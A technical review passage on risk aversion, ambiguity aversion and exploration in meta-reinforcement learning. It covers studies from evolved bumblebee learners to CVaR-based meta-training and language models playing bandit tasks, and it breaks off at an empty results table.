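In experiments with real bumblebees, about 85% of visits went to flowers that always held 2 µl of sugar solution. The other flowers held the same amount on average, with 6 µl in a third of them and nothing in the rest. Researchers usually explained this preference by assuming that extra nectar is worth less to a bee the more it already has. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, showed that learning alone can produce the preference.

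Their simulation had the same two levels as meta-reinforcement learning. In the inner loop, a bee with a small neural network learned which flower colour to visit over 100 landings. In the outer loop, a genetic algorithm selected the bees that collected the most nectar and varied their genes, which determined the learning rule and learning rate. One colour gave 0.7 µl every time and the other gave 1 µl in a fifth of its flowers. The program swapped the colours partway through each bee's life, so a fixed preference gave no advantage. Five of the ten evolutionary runs produced bees that learned from reward.

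Niv and colleagues then tested these bees on one colour that always gave 0.5 µl and another that gave 1 µl half the time. The bees consistently preferred the sure colour. They could have inherited this preference, because the sure flower had also been the better one during evolution. The researchers therefore evolved new bees among flowers where one colour always gave 0.8 µl and the other always gave 0.3 µl. These bees also preferred the sure colour the first time they met a variable one.

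The cause is the way the bees update their expectations. In a simplified form, the rule is

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,(R - W)$$

where W is the nectar that the bee expects from a colour, R is what it has just received and η is the learning rate. The evolved rates were around 0.8. A bee that expects 0.5 µl and finds an empty flower lowers its expectation to 0.1. It then goes to the sure colour, and its expectation of the variable one stays at 0.1 until it happens to try that colour again.

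Niv and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how a bee chooses, it visits the variable colour less than half the time at any learning rate above zero. The proportion of visits to that colour falls as the learning rate rises. Simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* also produced risk aversion when the learning rate was high or when the learner nearly always took the option that looked best.

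A high learning rate helped the bees notice when the colours had swapped. Selection for average nectar in a changing environment thus produced learners that avoid variable flowers, although the objective did not penalise variance. But the bees could store only a running estimate for each colour, whereas the networks used in meta-reinforcement learning can also store how much evidence supports each estimate.

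### Whether meta-trained agents inherit the bias

A Bayes-optimal agent can look risk-averse even though it isn't averse to variance and doesn't overweight a short run of bad luck. Suppose a task has three pulls, a known arm that always pays 0.5, and an unknown arm that pays 1 with a hidden probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best policy tries the unknown arm first. If it fails, its estimated payoff drops to 1/3, and the agent takes the known arm for the last two pulls. If it succeeds, the agent tries it again. After a second success, the agent stays with the unknown arm, but after a failure, the two arms have the same expected payoff.

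In tasks where the hidden probability happens to be 0.5, the arms are equally good. If the agent breaks ties at random, it takes the known arm on the last pull in 62.5% of these tasks, even though it has no dislike of variance and makes no error in its reasoning. Denrell's earlier *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows more generally that a risk-neutral learner with an optimal policy can come to prefer a sure payoff to a variable one with the same mean.

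*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured something close to risk preference in five meta-trained agents with memory. The agents were trained on bandits with one arm with a certain payoff and one with a risky payoff, and each agent had a different value of β, the parameter for risk attitude. The researchers varied the payoffs and recorded which arm each agent chose on its last pull, the 20th. The agent with β at 0 should have been indifferent between arms with the same mean payoff, but it "appears to be slightly risk-averse".

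This was a single agent, and by the 20th pull its choice depended on what it had sampled earlier. The slight aversion could come from imperfect training, but a Bayes-optimal agent might show it too. No published experiment seems to separate these explanations in a meta-trained agent.

### Agents with a limited description length

Limited capacity is another possible source of bias. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, trained RL² agents under a limit on how much information their weights could contain:

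$$\max_{\Lambda}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\left[q(W \mid \Lambda)\,\|\,p(W)\right] \le C$$

Here H is the number of pulls. The program draws the weights W from a distribution q, whose settings Λ it adjusts during training. The KL term measures how far q has moved from a starting distribution p. It is the agent's description length, the amount of information, in nats, needed to store its weights (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A small C allows only a simple strategy.

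Binz and Schulz trained agents with capacity limits from 1 to 10,000 nats on two-armed bandits with ten pulls each. Below 100 nats, the agents tended to choose the arm with the higher estimated mean, but with a lot of randomness. Above 100 nats, they increasingly behaved like Thompson sampling, choosing more randomly when they were less certain. From about 1,000 nats, they also began to show a small preference for the arm they knew less about. An agent with little capacity may therefore explore by accident rather than by seeking information. Both arms were equally noisy, so this experiment couldn't reveal an aversion to variance.

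A second experiment used the Iowa Gambling Task, a test from psychology with 100 choices among four arms. Two high-risk arms give 100 points each time but carry penalties that average 125, for a net loss of 25. Two low-risk arms give 50 points with penalties that average 25, for a net gain of 25. Agents with a long description length mostly chose the low-risk arms, while those with a sufficiently short one mostly chose the high-risk arms. Binz and Schulz explain that the constant gain is easier to estimate than the irregular penalty, so a limited agent learns about the gain and neglects the penalty.

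The small agents were thus less cautious. This doesn't show that they preferred variance, because the high-risk arms also had a lower mean, which the agents had misjudged.

Biased sampling can also favour a dangerous option. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* notes that risk-seeking can emerge when an option's outcomes are negatively skewed, as when large losses are rare. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 in 90% of pulls and −9 in the rest, for a mean of 0. After five pulls, 59% of learners will not have seen a loss, and those of them that rely on averages will value the arm at 1. The hot stove effect can keep an agent away from such an option only after the agent has experienced a loss.

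### Telling dislike of risk from unwillingness to explore

To find out why an agent avoids a variable arm, researchers could tell it the odds and allow it only one pull. The agent then has no later pull in which to use what it learns, so a reluctance to explore can't explain its choice. An agent without language can learn the odds if the program first pulls both arms many times and shows it the results. Grau-Moya and colleagues draw a similar contrast with boxes of marbles that display some odds and hide others.

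Suppose the sure arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the variable arm gives 1 with a known probability p and 0 otherwise. An agent that cares only about the mean switches to the variable arm once p exceeds 0.5. An agent that subtracts the variance from the mean (β = −1) values the variable arm at p − p(1 − p) = p², so it switches only once p exceeds about 0.71. The switching point therefore measures how risk-averse the agent is.

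When the odds are hidden, researchers can vary the number of pulls left. In the original two-arm example, an agent that maximises expected reward explores only when at least three pulls are left, while an agent stuck in the local optimum of not exploring always takes the known arm.

| Reason for avoiding the arm | Odds known, equal means, one pull | Odds known, variable arm much better, one pull | Odds hidden, many pulls |
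|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of variance | Sure arm | Variable arm | May still try the variable arm |
| Biased sampling | No preference | Variable arm | Tries the variable arm, drops it after bad luck |
| Too few pulls to explore | No preference | Variable arm | Starts to try the variable arm |
| Fixed habit of taking the sure arm | Sure arm | Sure arm | Never tries the variable arm |

Binz and Schulz used a task of this kind. The agent first sees the results of four forced pulls, then makes either one or six free choices. If the agent has seen one arm once and the other three times, choosing the less familiar arm counts as seeking information. The agents did this more often when they had six choices left, and the difference was larger for agents with longer description lengths. They also chose the arm with the lower estimated mean more often with six choices left, but here description length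 made no difference.

Another test is to show the agent the reward it would have received from the arm it didn't choose. The agent then keeps getting evidence about an arm it avoids after bad luck, so avoidance due to biased sampling should fade, while a dislike of variance should remain. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports a related test with people, in which an option got better or worse over time. When people saw only the payoffs of their own choices, they picked the better option 67% of the time if the changing option had got worse, but 44% if it had improved. When they saw all payoffs, the figures were 64% and 52%. The gap narrowed but didn't close, so the hot stove effect can't be the only cause.

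An agent's choices are poor evidence of its risk preference while it can still use what it learns from them. *A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* shows that a more risk-averse agent may pull the risky arm more often, because what it learns reduces the risk it faces later. The agent also needs training on the format of the test, including forced pulls, visible payoffs for both arms and different numbers of pulls. Lange and Sprekeler's agents adjusted poorly to lifetimes they hadn't trained on, and an agent that has only seen the results of its own choices may react to a long series of forced pulls in ways unrelated to risk.

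## Training agents to avoid risk or the unknown

Designers sometimes want a cautious agent, but standard meta-training doesn't reliably produce one. Grau-Moya and colleagues keep the usual objective and change the experience the agent trains on. They teach an agent to avoid risk by making chance outcomes worse in training than they would really be. They teach it to avoid the unknown by exposing it to unfamiliar things that give low rewards.

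### Bad luck as a training method

In ordinary training, the program draws the outcome of each action from the task's real odds. For risk aversion, Grau-Moya and colleagues replace these odds with

$$\rho(o \mid a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,T(o \mid a)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$$

Here T(o | a) is the real probability of outcome o after action a, V(o) is the agent's current estimate of how much reward o is worth, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a negative β, the outcomes the agent values least become more likely. With a positive β, the outcomes it values most become more likely, which teaches it to seek risk.

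If an arm pays 1 or 0 with equal probability on every pull, setting β to −1 lowers the chance of a 1 during training from 50% to about 27%. The agent therefore learns to value the arm at 0.27 and prefers a sure 0.5. A sure arm has only one outcome, so its value doesn't change. The agent would prefer the variable arm only if its real chance of paying 1 were above 73%.

The connection with variance comes from asking how the learned value Q changes with β. At β = 0 it equals the real mean. Its slope is

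$$\frac{\partial Q(a)}{\partial \beta} = \sum_o \rho(o \mid a)\,V(o)^2 - \Big(\sum_o \rho(o \mid a)\,V(o)\Big)^2$$

which is the variance of V under the altered odds. For β close to zero, the agent's valuation is therefore approximately the mean plus β times the variance. For the arm above, the approximation gives 0.25, close to the exact 0.27. It fails when the stakes are large. If the arm pays 100 or 0, the approximation gives 50 − 2,500 = −2,450, although the arm never pays less than 0. The resampled value stays just above 0. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so designers who multiply every reward by ten make the agent more cautious without meaning to.

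In larger tasks, the program can't list every outcome, so it draws several candidate next states from the real dynamics. It uses the network to estimate each one's value V, then picks one with probability proportional to e^{βV}. The agent learns from the chosen state as if it had occurred naturally. Grau-Moya and colleagues first tried taking the best or worst of N candidates, but even two candidates produced behaviour that was too extreme.

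All the candidates come from the agent's current task, so the method can train the agent to avoid randomness within a task, but not uncertainty about which task it faces. In the two-arm example, the unknown arm gives the same reward at every pull within a task, so the candidates are identical and resampling changes nothing. An agent trained this way would still try the unknown arm when it has three pulls, and would still risk −10 when it has fifty.

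### Urns with stated and hidden odds

The experiments use two urns of ten marbles each. A green marble gives a reward of 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. The certain urn holds marbles of a single colour, and the other holds a random mixture. In the tests, the certain urn's marbles are always white, so its reward is 0.

In the first experiment, the agent sees the contents of both urns and chooses once. An agent that considers only the mean should pick the mixed urn whenever it has more green marbles than red, which is true of 30 of the 66 possible mixtures. With β at −1, the altered odds favour the mixed urn only if it has more than 7.4 green marbles for every red one, which is true of only 12 mixtures.

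Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five agents for each value of β. Agents with β = −1 chose the certain urn most of the time. As β rose, agents chose the mixed urn more often, and the change was largest for the mixtures with the most variable payoffs. The paper shows these results as shaded plots without rates, so it is hard to say how closely the agents matched the theory. Agents with β = 0 were not quite risk-neutral, perhaps because of noise in training or because Q-learning tends to overestimate values.

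In the second experiment, the agent had 20 pulls and saw only the marbles it drew, not the urns' contents. All agents with β ≤ 0 started with the certain urn, which is sensible even for a risk-neutral agent because a single draw reveals everything about an urn of one colour. Their behaviour then diverged and was fairly stable after the eighth pull. Agents with β = −1 tended to stay with the certain urn, while those with a higher β drew more often from the mixed one.

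### Learning to avoid the unfamiliar

To be averse to ambiguity, an agent needs a way to detect when it doesn't know the odds. Grau-Moya and colleagues provide one by training an ensemble of 20 networks, each with different starting weights, on urns of green, red and white marbles. The networks produce nearly the same values for urns with familiar contents, because they have all learned the same optimal solution. Their values differ when an urn contains a new colour, because nothing in their training determined the answer.

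The researchers then freeze the ensemble and train another network, the top policy, to make the choices. Its tasks also include blue marbles, which the ensemble has never encountered. The top policy can't see the marbles and receives only the average and standard deviation of the ensemble's 20 values for each urn. If blue marbles pay −1, it learns that disagreement within the ensemble goes with low reward, and if they pay 1 or 2, it learns the opposite. Hiding the marbles matters because a network that could see them might just learn to avoid blue, which wouldn't help with other new colours.

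The tests replaced blue with yellow, a colour that neither the ensemble nor the top policy had been trained on. The ensemble's disagreement grew with the number of yellow marbles, while its average value still rose with the number of green marbles and fell with the number of red ones. As the number of yellow marbles increased, a top policy trained on bad blue marbles chose the certain urn more often, while one trained on good blue marbles chose the urn containing yellow more often. When the contents were hidden and the agents had 20 pulls, all of them again started with the certain urn, and the ambiguity-averse ones then mostly stayed with it.

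A gridworld experiment tested the method in a setting where the agent has to move around. Twenty marbles lie in a room with 64 accessible squares, and the agent sees up to two squares in each direction. The ensemble trained on green and red marbles, and the top policy also encountered blue ones worth either 1 or −1. Grey marbles appeared only at test time. Over 200 random layouts of 80 steps each, the agent with good experience of blue marbles picked up more grey ones, while still collecting green and avoiding red. The agent with bad experience picked up fewer grey marbles and slightly fewer green ones, because avoiding both red and grey made the green marbles harder to reach.

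In these experiments, the top policy maximises its average training reward like any other meta-trained agent. It is cautious because it has learned to expect low reward from unfamiliar things, which is useful only where that expectation is correct. If grey marbles were worth 1, the agent would lose reward by avoiding them. The method also depends on disagreement within the ensemble. If all 20 networks make the same mistake about a new object, the top policy receives no signal to be cautious.

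Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that ambiguity aversion is more than pessimism, and cite Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments. People avoid an urn whose mixture of two colours is unknown, and still avoid it after the colours' payoffs are swapped. A single belief about the contents can't explain both choices, because a belief that makes the urn a bad bet before the swap makes it a good one afterwards. None of the five experiments includes such a swap, so simple pessimism about new colours could also account for the agents' behaviour.

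### Scoring an agent on its worst tasks

A designer who worries about uncertainty over tasks can score the agent on the tasks where it does worst. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, brought it to meta-reinforcement learning with the objective

$$J_\alpha = \mathrm{CVaR}^{\alpha}_{\tau}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \tau]\,\big]$$

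where τ is a task and R is the agent's return in it. The inner average evens out luck within a task, and the outer one covers only the worst share of tasks. With α = 1 this is the ordinary objective, and as α approaches 0, only the single worst task counts. The objective therefore penalises the uncertainty that resampling outcomes leaves untouched.

In the two-arm example with α = 0.7, an agent that tries the unknown arm once earns 0.5(n − 1) in the 70% of tasks where the arm is bad, and only those tasks count toward the score. An agent that never tries it earns 0.5n in every task. Trying the arm lowers the score by 0.5 for any number of pulls n, so the agent never tries it, even with a million pulls and a 30% chance of doubling its reward.

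With a larger α, some good tasks enter the score. The worst 80% of tasks, for example, are the 70% with a bad arm and 10% with a good one, so the arm is good in one in eight of the tasks that count. The agent behaves like a risk-neutral agent with that more pessimistic prior. If a bad arm pays −L, trying it is worthwhile when

$$n > \frac{1.4\,(0.5 + L)}{\alpha - 0.7}$$

| Share of tasks that counts | Pulls needed, bad arm pays 0 | Pulls needed, bad arm pays −10 |
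|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 50 |
| 90% | 4 | 74 |
| 80% | 8 | 148 |
| 75% | 15 | 295 |
| 70% or less | never | never |

Neither side of the 70% threshold is quite what a safety-minded designer would want. Above it, the agent accepts any finite loss if the trial is long enough, as a risk-neutral agent does. At or below it, the agent refuses harmless tries as well as ruinous ones. The threshold depends on how common bad arms are, which designers may not know when they choose α.

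### Finding the hard tasks

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as a prediction of the return, to reduce noise in the updates. This can bias training on the worst share of single attempts. Each update changes how likely those attempts are, so a baseline other than the exact cut-off value can push training in the wrong direction. Greenberg and colleagues proved that this bias disappears when the worst share consists of tasks rather than attempts, because the policy can't change how often a task occurs.

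The simpler algorithm, CVaR-ML, ranks the tasks in each batch by return and trains only on the worst ones. When α is 0.01, it discards 99 of every 100 tasks. The other algorithm, RoML, draws more hard tasks and trains on every task it draws. After each batch, it shifts the distribution of training tasks towards roughly the fifth with the lowest returns. To use RoML, designers must be able to choose the training tasks and describe them with a few adjustable numbers, such as the amount of rain.

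Tasks in the Khazad Dum gridworld differ in how much it rains. The agent can reach its target by a short route over an exposed bridge or by a longer, safe route. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and an agent that falls can't reach the target in that episode. VariBAD, trained to maximize average return, learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. With α at 0.01, both CVaR-ML and RoML learned to take the longer route. RoML's average return was still competitive, and it learned much faster than CVaR-ML. A trial has four episodes, so an agent could in principle test the bridge once and use what it learned. But rain affects the agent only on the bridge, so an agent that always takes the longer route never discovers when the weather is dry.

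Training on hard tasks doesn't always produce timid behaviour. Greenberg and colleagues also ran 18 comparisons on simulated bodies whose goals or physical properties changed from task to task, and RoML improved the return over the worst 5% of tasks in all of them. For a running cheetah of varying mass, this return rose from 1,072 to 1,259, though for an ant it rose only from 1,370 to 1,385. The average return over all tasks also improved slightly in five comparisons. A simulated humanoid learned to cope with a heavy body by leaning forward and letting gravity pull it along. The worst tasks here required skill, which the agents gained through extra practice. CVaR-ML failed to learn any of the cheetah tasks, perhaps because it discarded so much of each batch.

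Recent methods try to identify hard tasks without running the agent on them. In model predictive task sampling, a separate model learns from past results to predict how badly the agent will do on each candidate task, and the agent trains on the tasks with the worst predictions. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* that these predictions describe the agent before its latest update, which may change which tasks are hardest. Their predictor uses the most recent batch of results to forecast difficulty one update ahead.

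For a simulated walker with varying target speeds, their method raised the average return over the worst 10% of tasks to −1.5, compared with −27.9 for the earlier predictor and −34.2 for tasks drawn at random. In a reaching task, however, it scored −27.8, slightly below the −26.5 of a baseline that draws on Greenberg and colleagues' work. Wen and colleagues also used the predictor to choose arithmetic puzzles of medium difficulty for training a language model. This choice speeds up learning but is unrelated to risk aversion.

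All these methods assume that the training tasks show how bad the worst cases are. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests what happens when data are scarce, using a simulated car that plans a route from a fixed set of past observations. The short route is better on average, but it crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, which is consistent with a 10% chance of a crash in each cell. At that rate, five observations of a cell would include no crash 59% of the time. A risk-averse agent that relied on a single best estimate of the danger was unsafe while the hazardous cells had few observations. An agent with the same risk-averse objective that kept a set of plausible estimates was safe throughout. Risk aversion can therefore fail without some aversion to ambiguity, because an agent can't avoid a danger that is missing from its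 estimates.

### When caution prevents learning

As with the hot stove effect, a cautious agent that avoids the unknown arm, the bridge or the grey marbles gets no evidence that could change its behaviour. Caution can also limit exploration during training. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) examines algorithms that explore by randomly varying the policy's settings. This makes the rewards vary too, so a penalty on variable reward also penalises exploration. In a one-dimensional example, a risk-averse update always reduced the random variation, while a risk-seeking one could increase it. A risk-averse agent may therefore settle on a poor policy before trying the alternatives.

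An objective based only on the worst attempts has a related fault, because it ignores the attempts that went well. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under certain conditions this leaves training stuck in a local optimum. Their remedy is to sample episodes with poor conditions, such as bad weather, but still let the agent learn from the strategies that succeed in them.

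Theoretical work suggests that a stronger attitude to risk increases an agent's regret, the value it loses while learning compared with the best policy. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses two algorithms that assign optimistic values to options they have rarely tried. Their regret grows exponentially with the strength of the risk preference and with the length of an episode, whether the preference is for or against risk. For a risk-neutral learner, regret grows much more slowly with episode length.

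Risk aversion can also encourage exploration when the agent's usual option is the uncertain one. Suppose exactly one of two machines works in each task, and in 80% of tasks it is the usual one. The agent must commit to one machine and gets a reward of 1 if it works, but it can first give up 0.3 to inspect them. Committing at once yields 0.8 on average and inspecting yields 0.7, so a risk-neutral agent doesn't inspect. An agent scored on its worst 20% of tasks does inspect, because it would get 0 in those tasks by committing at once and 0.7 by inspecting. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025) proves a general version of this result for decision-makers with a standard form of risk aversion. When the status quo is uncertain, exploring works like insurance, and its value rises with risk aversion and with the uncertainty. Caution therefore discourages exploration most when the agent has a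 familiar option it knows is safe, as in the two-arm example.

### Optimistic exploration with a cautious final policy

Making the agent less cautious as it gathers evidence can ease the conflict. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works, so the agent gives more weight to the worse of the models that still fit its data. Its estimates of future reward tend to be too low at first, but they approach the true values as data accumulate and fewer models remain plausible. The agent explores by posterior sampling to keep gathering data. In bandits where payoffs depend on observed features, the method's average regret per step approaches zero, even by the ordinary risk-neutral measure.

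Another approach uses one policy for exploring and another for the final behaviour. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) train a policy to earn reward while keeping the average cost of its worst episodes below a limit. Their method, ORAC, collects training data with a second policy that explores more. At each step, the second policy starts from the first policy's usual action and shifts it towards actions that might bring more reward or less cost than current estimates suggest.

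The optimism comes from disagreement between networks, the same signal that Grau-Moya and colleagues use. Several networks estimate the reward and cost of an action. Where they disagree, ORAC uses a reward estimate above their average and a cost estimate below it, which makes unfamiliar actions more attractive. Each cost network also predicts how much costs vary by chance, and ORAC still counts the worst part of that range. During training, the agent is therefore averse to risk but drawn to ambiguity. The optimistic adjustment shrinks to zero by the end of training, leaving only the cautious policy.

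McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always has a cost of 4. The agent can't see in advance whether a guard is present, and the cost limit is 5. If guards appear in 15% of episodes, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit, but its cost in the worst 5% of episodes is 20. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long route.

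A risk-neutral algorithm took the short route in all ten training runs. WCSAC, the risk-averse algorithm that ORAC builds on, found the long route in only six. In the other four, it took neither route, probably because it had overestimated the cost of the long one and stopped exploring it. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs. With guards in 10% of episodes, WCSAC succeeded in three runs and ORAC in eight. Even so, the researchers had to place a small bonus in a corner of the maze to encourage agents to explore the long route.

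ORAC's advantage was smaller in other tasks. In a task where a simulated robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 and WCSAC earned 33.8, a difference within the variation between runs. In a harder task with buttons to press, both algorithms exceeded the cost limit at the stricter risk setting. In a simulation of a building with power cuts, ORAC stayed within the limit and earned more reward than WCSAC, but less than the risk-neutral algorithm did.

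McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC aims for a safe final policy but doesn't guarantee safety while it explores. It also learns a single environment, so its final policy can stop exploring without losing much. A meta-trained agent still has to explore after deployment, and if its designers deploy only the cautious policy, it will be as unlikely to try the unknown arm as before.

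## Language models that learn from repeated attempts

A language model can become a meta-learner without an added memory because each word it produces depends on its context, the text that the program has fed into it. If the context includes a record of earlier attempts at the same task, the model can learn from them quickly and act differently on the next attempt while its weights stay fixed. The program deletes the record when the task changes, just as it resets the hidden state in RL². Reinforcement learning over many tasks slowly adjusts the weights so that the model makes better use of such records.

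A hidden state has a fixed size, whereas a language model's context keeps everything word for word until it is full. Designers also choose what goes into the context, such as full transcripts of earlier attempts, the model's own notes on them, or only a list of averages. Habits from the model's earlier training on text also affect how it explores before any meta-training begins.

### Exploration before meta-training

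In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that language models explored poorly in bandit problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Greedy Wins* that most models stuck with arms that had already given rewards, and that careful prompts helped mainly the strongest models, such as GPT-4.

Some newer models don't have this problem in simple bandits. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a bandit with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25. In the main experiments the payoffs had no noise, so one pull of each arm was enough to find the best. They named the arms with either random strings or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, the worst arm was called "Highest". The table gives each model's regret, where 0 means always pulling the best arm and 1 means always pulling the worst.

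| Model | Random names | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Qwen and Gemini did about as well as the standard algorithm when the arms had random names. When the arms were labeled with misleading ranks, Qwen and OLMo mostly pulled the worst one. These labels affected Gemini less, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation version with misleading product names. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and none of the three models was among the strongest of its time.

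Warning the models about misleading names while also telling them to explore made them try more arms. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. A designer who tests a model only on tasks with sensible names can't tell how much of its success comes from learning and how much from guessing what the names mean.

### Four ways to train a bandit player

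Chen and colleagues studied how training affects exploration. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and bandits with five arms and 50 pulls. In the Gaussian bandits, the arms' mean payoffs came from a normal distribution centered on 0, and each pull added noise. In the Bernoulli bandits, each arm paid 1 or 0, with a hidden probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Before each pull, the prompt listed how often the model had pulled each arm and the arm's average payoff. The model then wrote out its reasoning and named an arm.

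Three of the four training methods used reinforcement learning, each with a different reward. The first was the raw payoff. The second rated the chosen arm by its true mean μ, which removes the noise:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{chosen}} - \mu_{\text{worst}}}{\mu_{\text{best}} - \mu_{\text{worst}}}$$

The third was 1 if the model picked the arm that UCB would have picked and 0 otherwise. UCB is a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely pulled arms to each arm's average. In the fourth method, which was supervised, the model learned to reproduce about 32,000 worked examples of the UCB calculation.

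Chen and colleagues write that the noise-free reward leaves the best policy unchanged in theory. Subtracting the same amount from every arm would leave it unchanged, but dividing by each task's own range changes how much each task counts. In the two-arm example with a bad arm that pays −10, pulling the bad arm scores 0 and pulling the known arm scores 1, and the scores would be the same if the bad arm paid −1,000. Trying the unknown arm then raises the expected score when there are at least three pulls, compared with at least 50 under raw payoffs. This reward may suit a bandit whose losses do no harm, but it doesn't reflect how large a loss is.

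In testing, each agent played 64 new bandits for 300 pulls each, six times as long as in training. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model in the Gaussian bandits. An agent counts as having abandoned the best arm if it never pulled that arm again after about the 50th pull.

| Policy | Average reward | Best arm pulled | Arm with highest average pulled, first 50 pulls | Bandits where it abandoned the best arm |
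|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest average | 1.01 | 72% | 90% | 16 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 67% | 0 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 83% | 2 |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 49% | 0 |
| Trained on raw payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 78% | 1 |
| Trained on noise-free rewards | 1.01 | 81% | 84% | 2 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 85% | 5 |
| Trained on worked examples | 1.05 | 81% | 84% | 4 |

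The untrained model never abandoned the best arm but kept pulling inferior ones, which is the opposite of the problem reported in 2024. Training raised its reward largely by making it exploit more. Average reward is a poor measure of exploration, as the first row shows. Always taking the arm with the highest average reward so far earned slightly more than Thompson sampling, even though it abandoned the best arm in a quarter of the bandits.

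Chen and colleagues conclude that training makes agents quit exploring too early. They also found that trained agents tended to pull the best arm either almost always or very rarely, as a purely greedy policy does. The counts of abandoned arms are weaker evidence, since the largest difference from UCB is five bandits versus two. The agent trained on raw payoffs did no worse than UCB on this measure, so the evidence for quitting early is strongest for the two agents that learned from UCB.

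Some early commitment may also be correct for the training objective. For the agents trained on payoffs, each pull counted 0.95 times as much as the one before, so all later pulls together were worth at most 19 pulls at full value. That gives an agent less reason to explore than a test of 300 pulls would. The prompt also didn't state how many pulls were left. *VRL-Bench* (2026) describes a scheduler, VEX², in which a language model does receive the number of attempts left, along with the history of failures, after a failed attempt. The model then divides the remaining attempts between repeating promising approaches and exploring alternatives.

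### How imitation became greedier than its teacher

The discount can't explain the behaviour of the agent that earned its reward by matching UCB, because its training gave no credit for later pulls. Its written reasoning offers a better clue. UCB uses the same bonus that can make ε-greedy risk-neutral, with C in place of ρ:

$$Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

Here Q_a is the arm's average payoff, and N_a and t again count the pulls of that arm and all pulls so far. The trained agent used a different formula in 98% of its reasoning:

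$$Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N_a+1)}{N_a}}$$

In the original formula, a neglected arm's bonus grows with t, so UCB eventually returns to every arm. In the agent's version, the bonus depends only on how many times that arm has been pulled. With C = 1, an arm pulled twice gets a UCB bonus of 1.40 after 50 total pulls and 1.69 after 300, while the agent's formula gives it 0.74 both times. The agent can therefore permanently abandon an arm that does badly on its first pulls, as in the hot stove effect.

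The agent didn't follow even this formula exactly. In one example, it gave an arm with two pulls a bonus of 0.549, which is what the formula gives without the square root. When it departed from the formula, it chose the arm with the highest average more than 86% of the time.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to what the reward favoured. As UCB gathers evidence, it increasingly picks the arm with the highest average. It did so in 83% of the first 50 pulls, so an agent could match most of its choices without learning when to explore. Early in training, the model used the correct formula but often got the arithmetic wrong, so training may have penalised the formula for those errors.

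This greedier agent still pulled the best arm more often on average than its teacher (86% of the time versus 81%), but it also gave up on the best arm entirely in more bandits. That tradeoff may be acceptable for an agent that plays thousands of small bandits, but much less so for one that gets a single important task.

### Model size and unfamiliar bandits

Unlike the larger model, the smaller model was already greedy before training. It took the arm with the highest average in 86% of its first 50 pulls and abandoned the best arm in 8 of 64 bandits. After training on noise-free rewards, it didn't abandon the best arm in any of them, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model greedier. But the smaller model learned little from payoffs. It pulled the best arm 33% of the time before training, 49% after training on raw payoffs and 57% after training on noise-free rewards. With worked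 examples, it reached 81%, the same as the larger model.

Most of the larger model's agents kept their regret low when moved from Gaussian to Bernoulli bandits or vice versa, although those trained on payoffs had more variable worst cases. They also coped with ten arms, where the untrained model soon stopped improving. But they did poorly when payoffs became noisier while the arms' means stayed close together. Finding the best arm then takes more pulls, and an agent that commits early makes more mistakes.

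The agent trained on worked examples from Bernoulli bandits failed in Gaussian bandits because its training included no negative payoffs. Its exploration rule works for any payoffs, but it couldn't do the calculations. In a noisy Gaussian bandit, it 78% of the time did not choose the arm with the highest value by its own calculation. Lowering all the arms' mean payoffs by 1 raised this share to 89%, and raising them by 1 lowered it to 44%.

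None of these bandits was deceptive, so the experiments don't test whether a language model would fall into the loop that Norman and Clune describe.

### Several attempts at one task

Jiang and colleagues used tasks in which each attempt is longer than a bandit pull, with up to three attempts per task. They compared their method, which trains across attempts, with GiGPO, the best single-attempt method they tested. Both methods used the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same number of attempts per update. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

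| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
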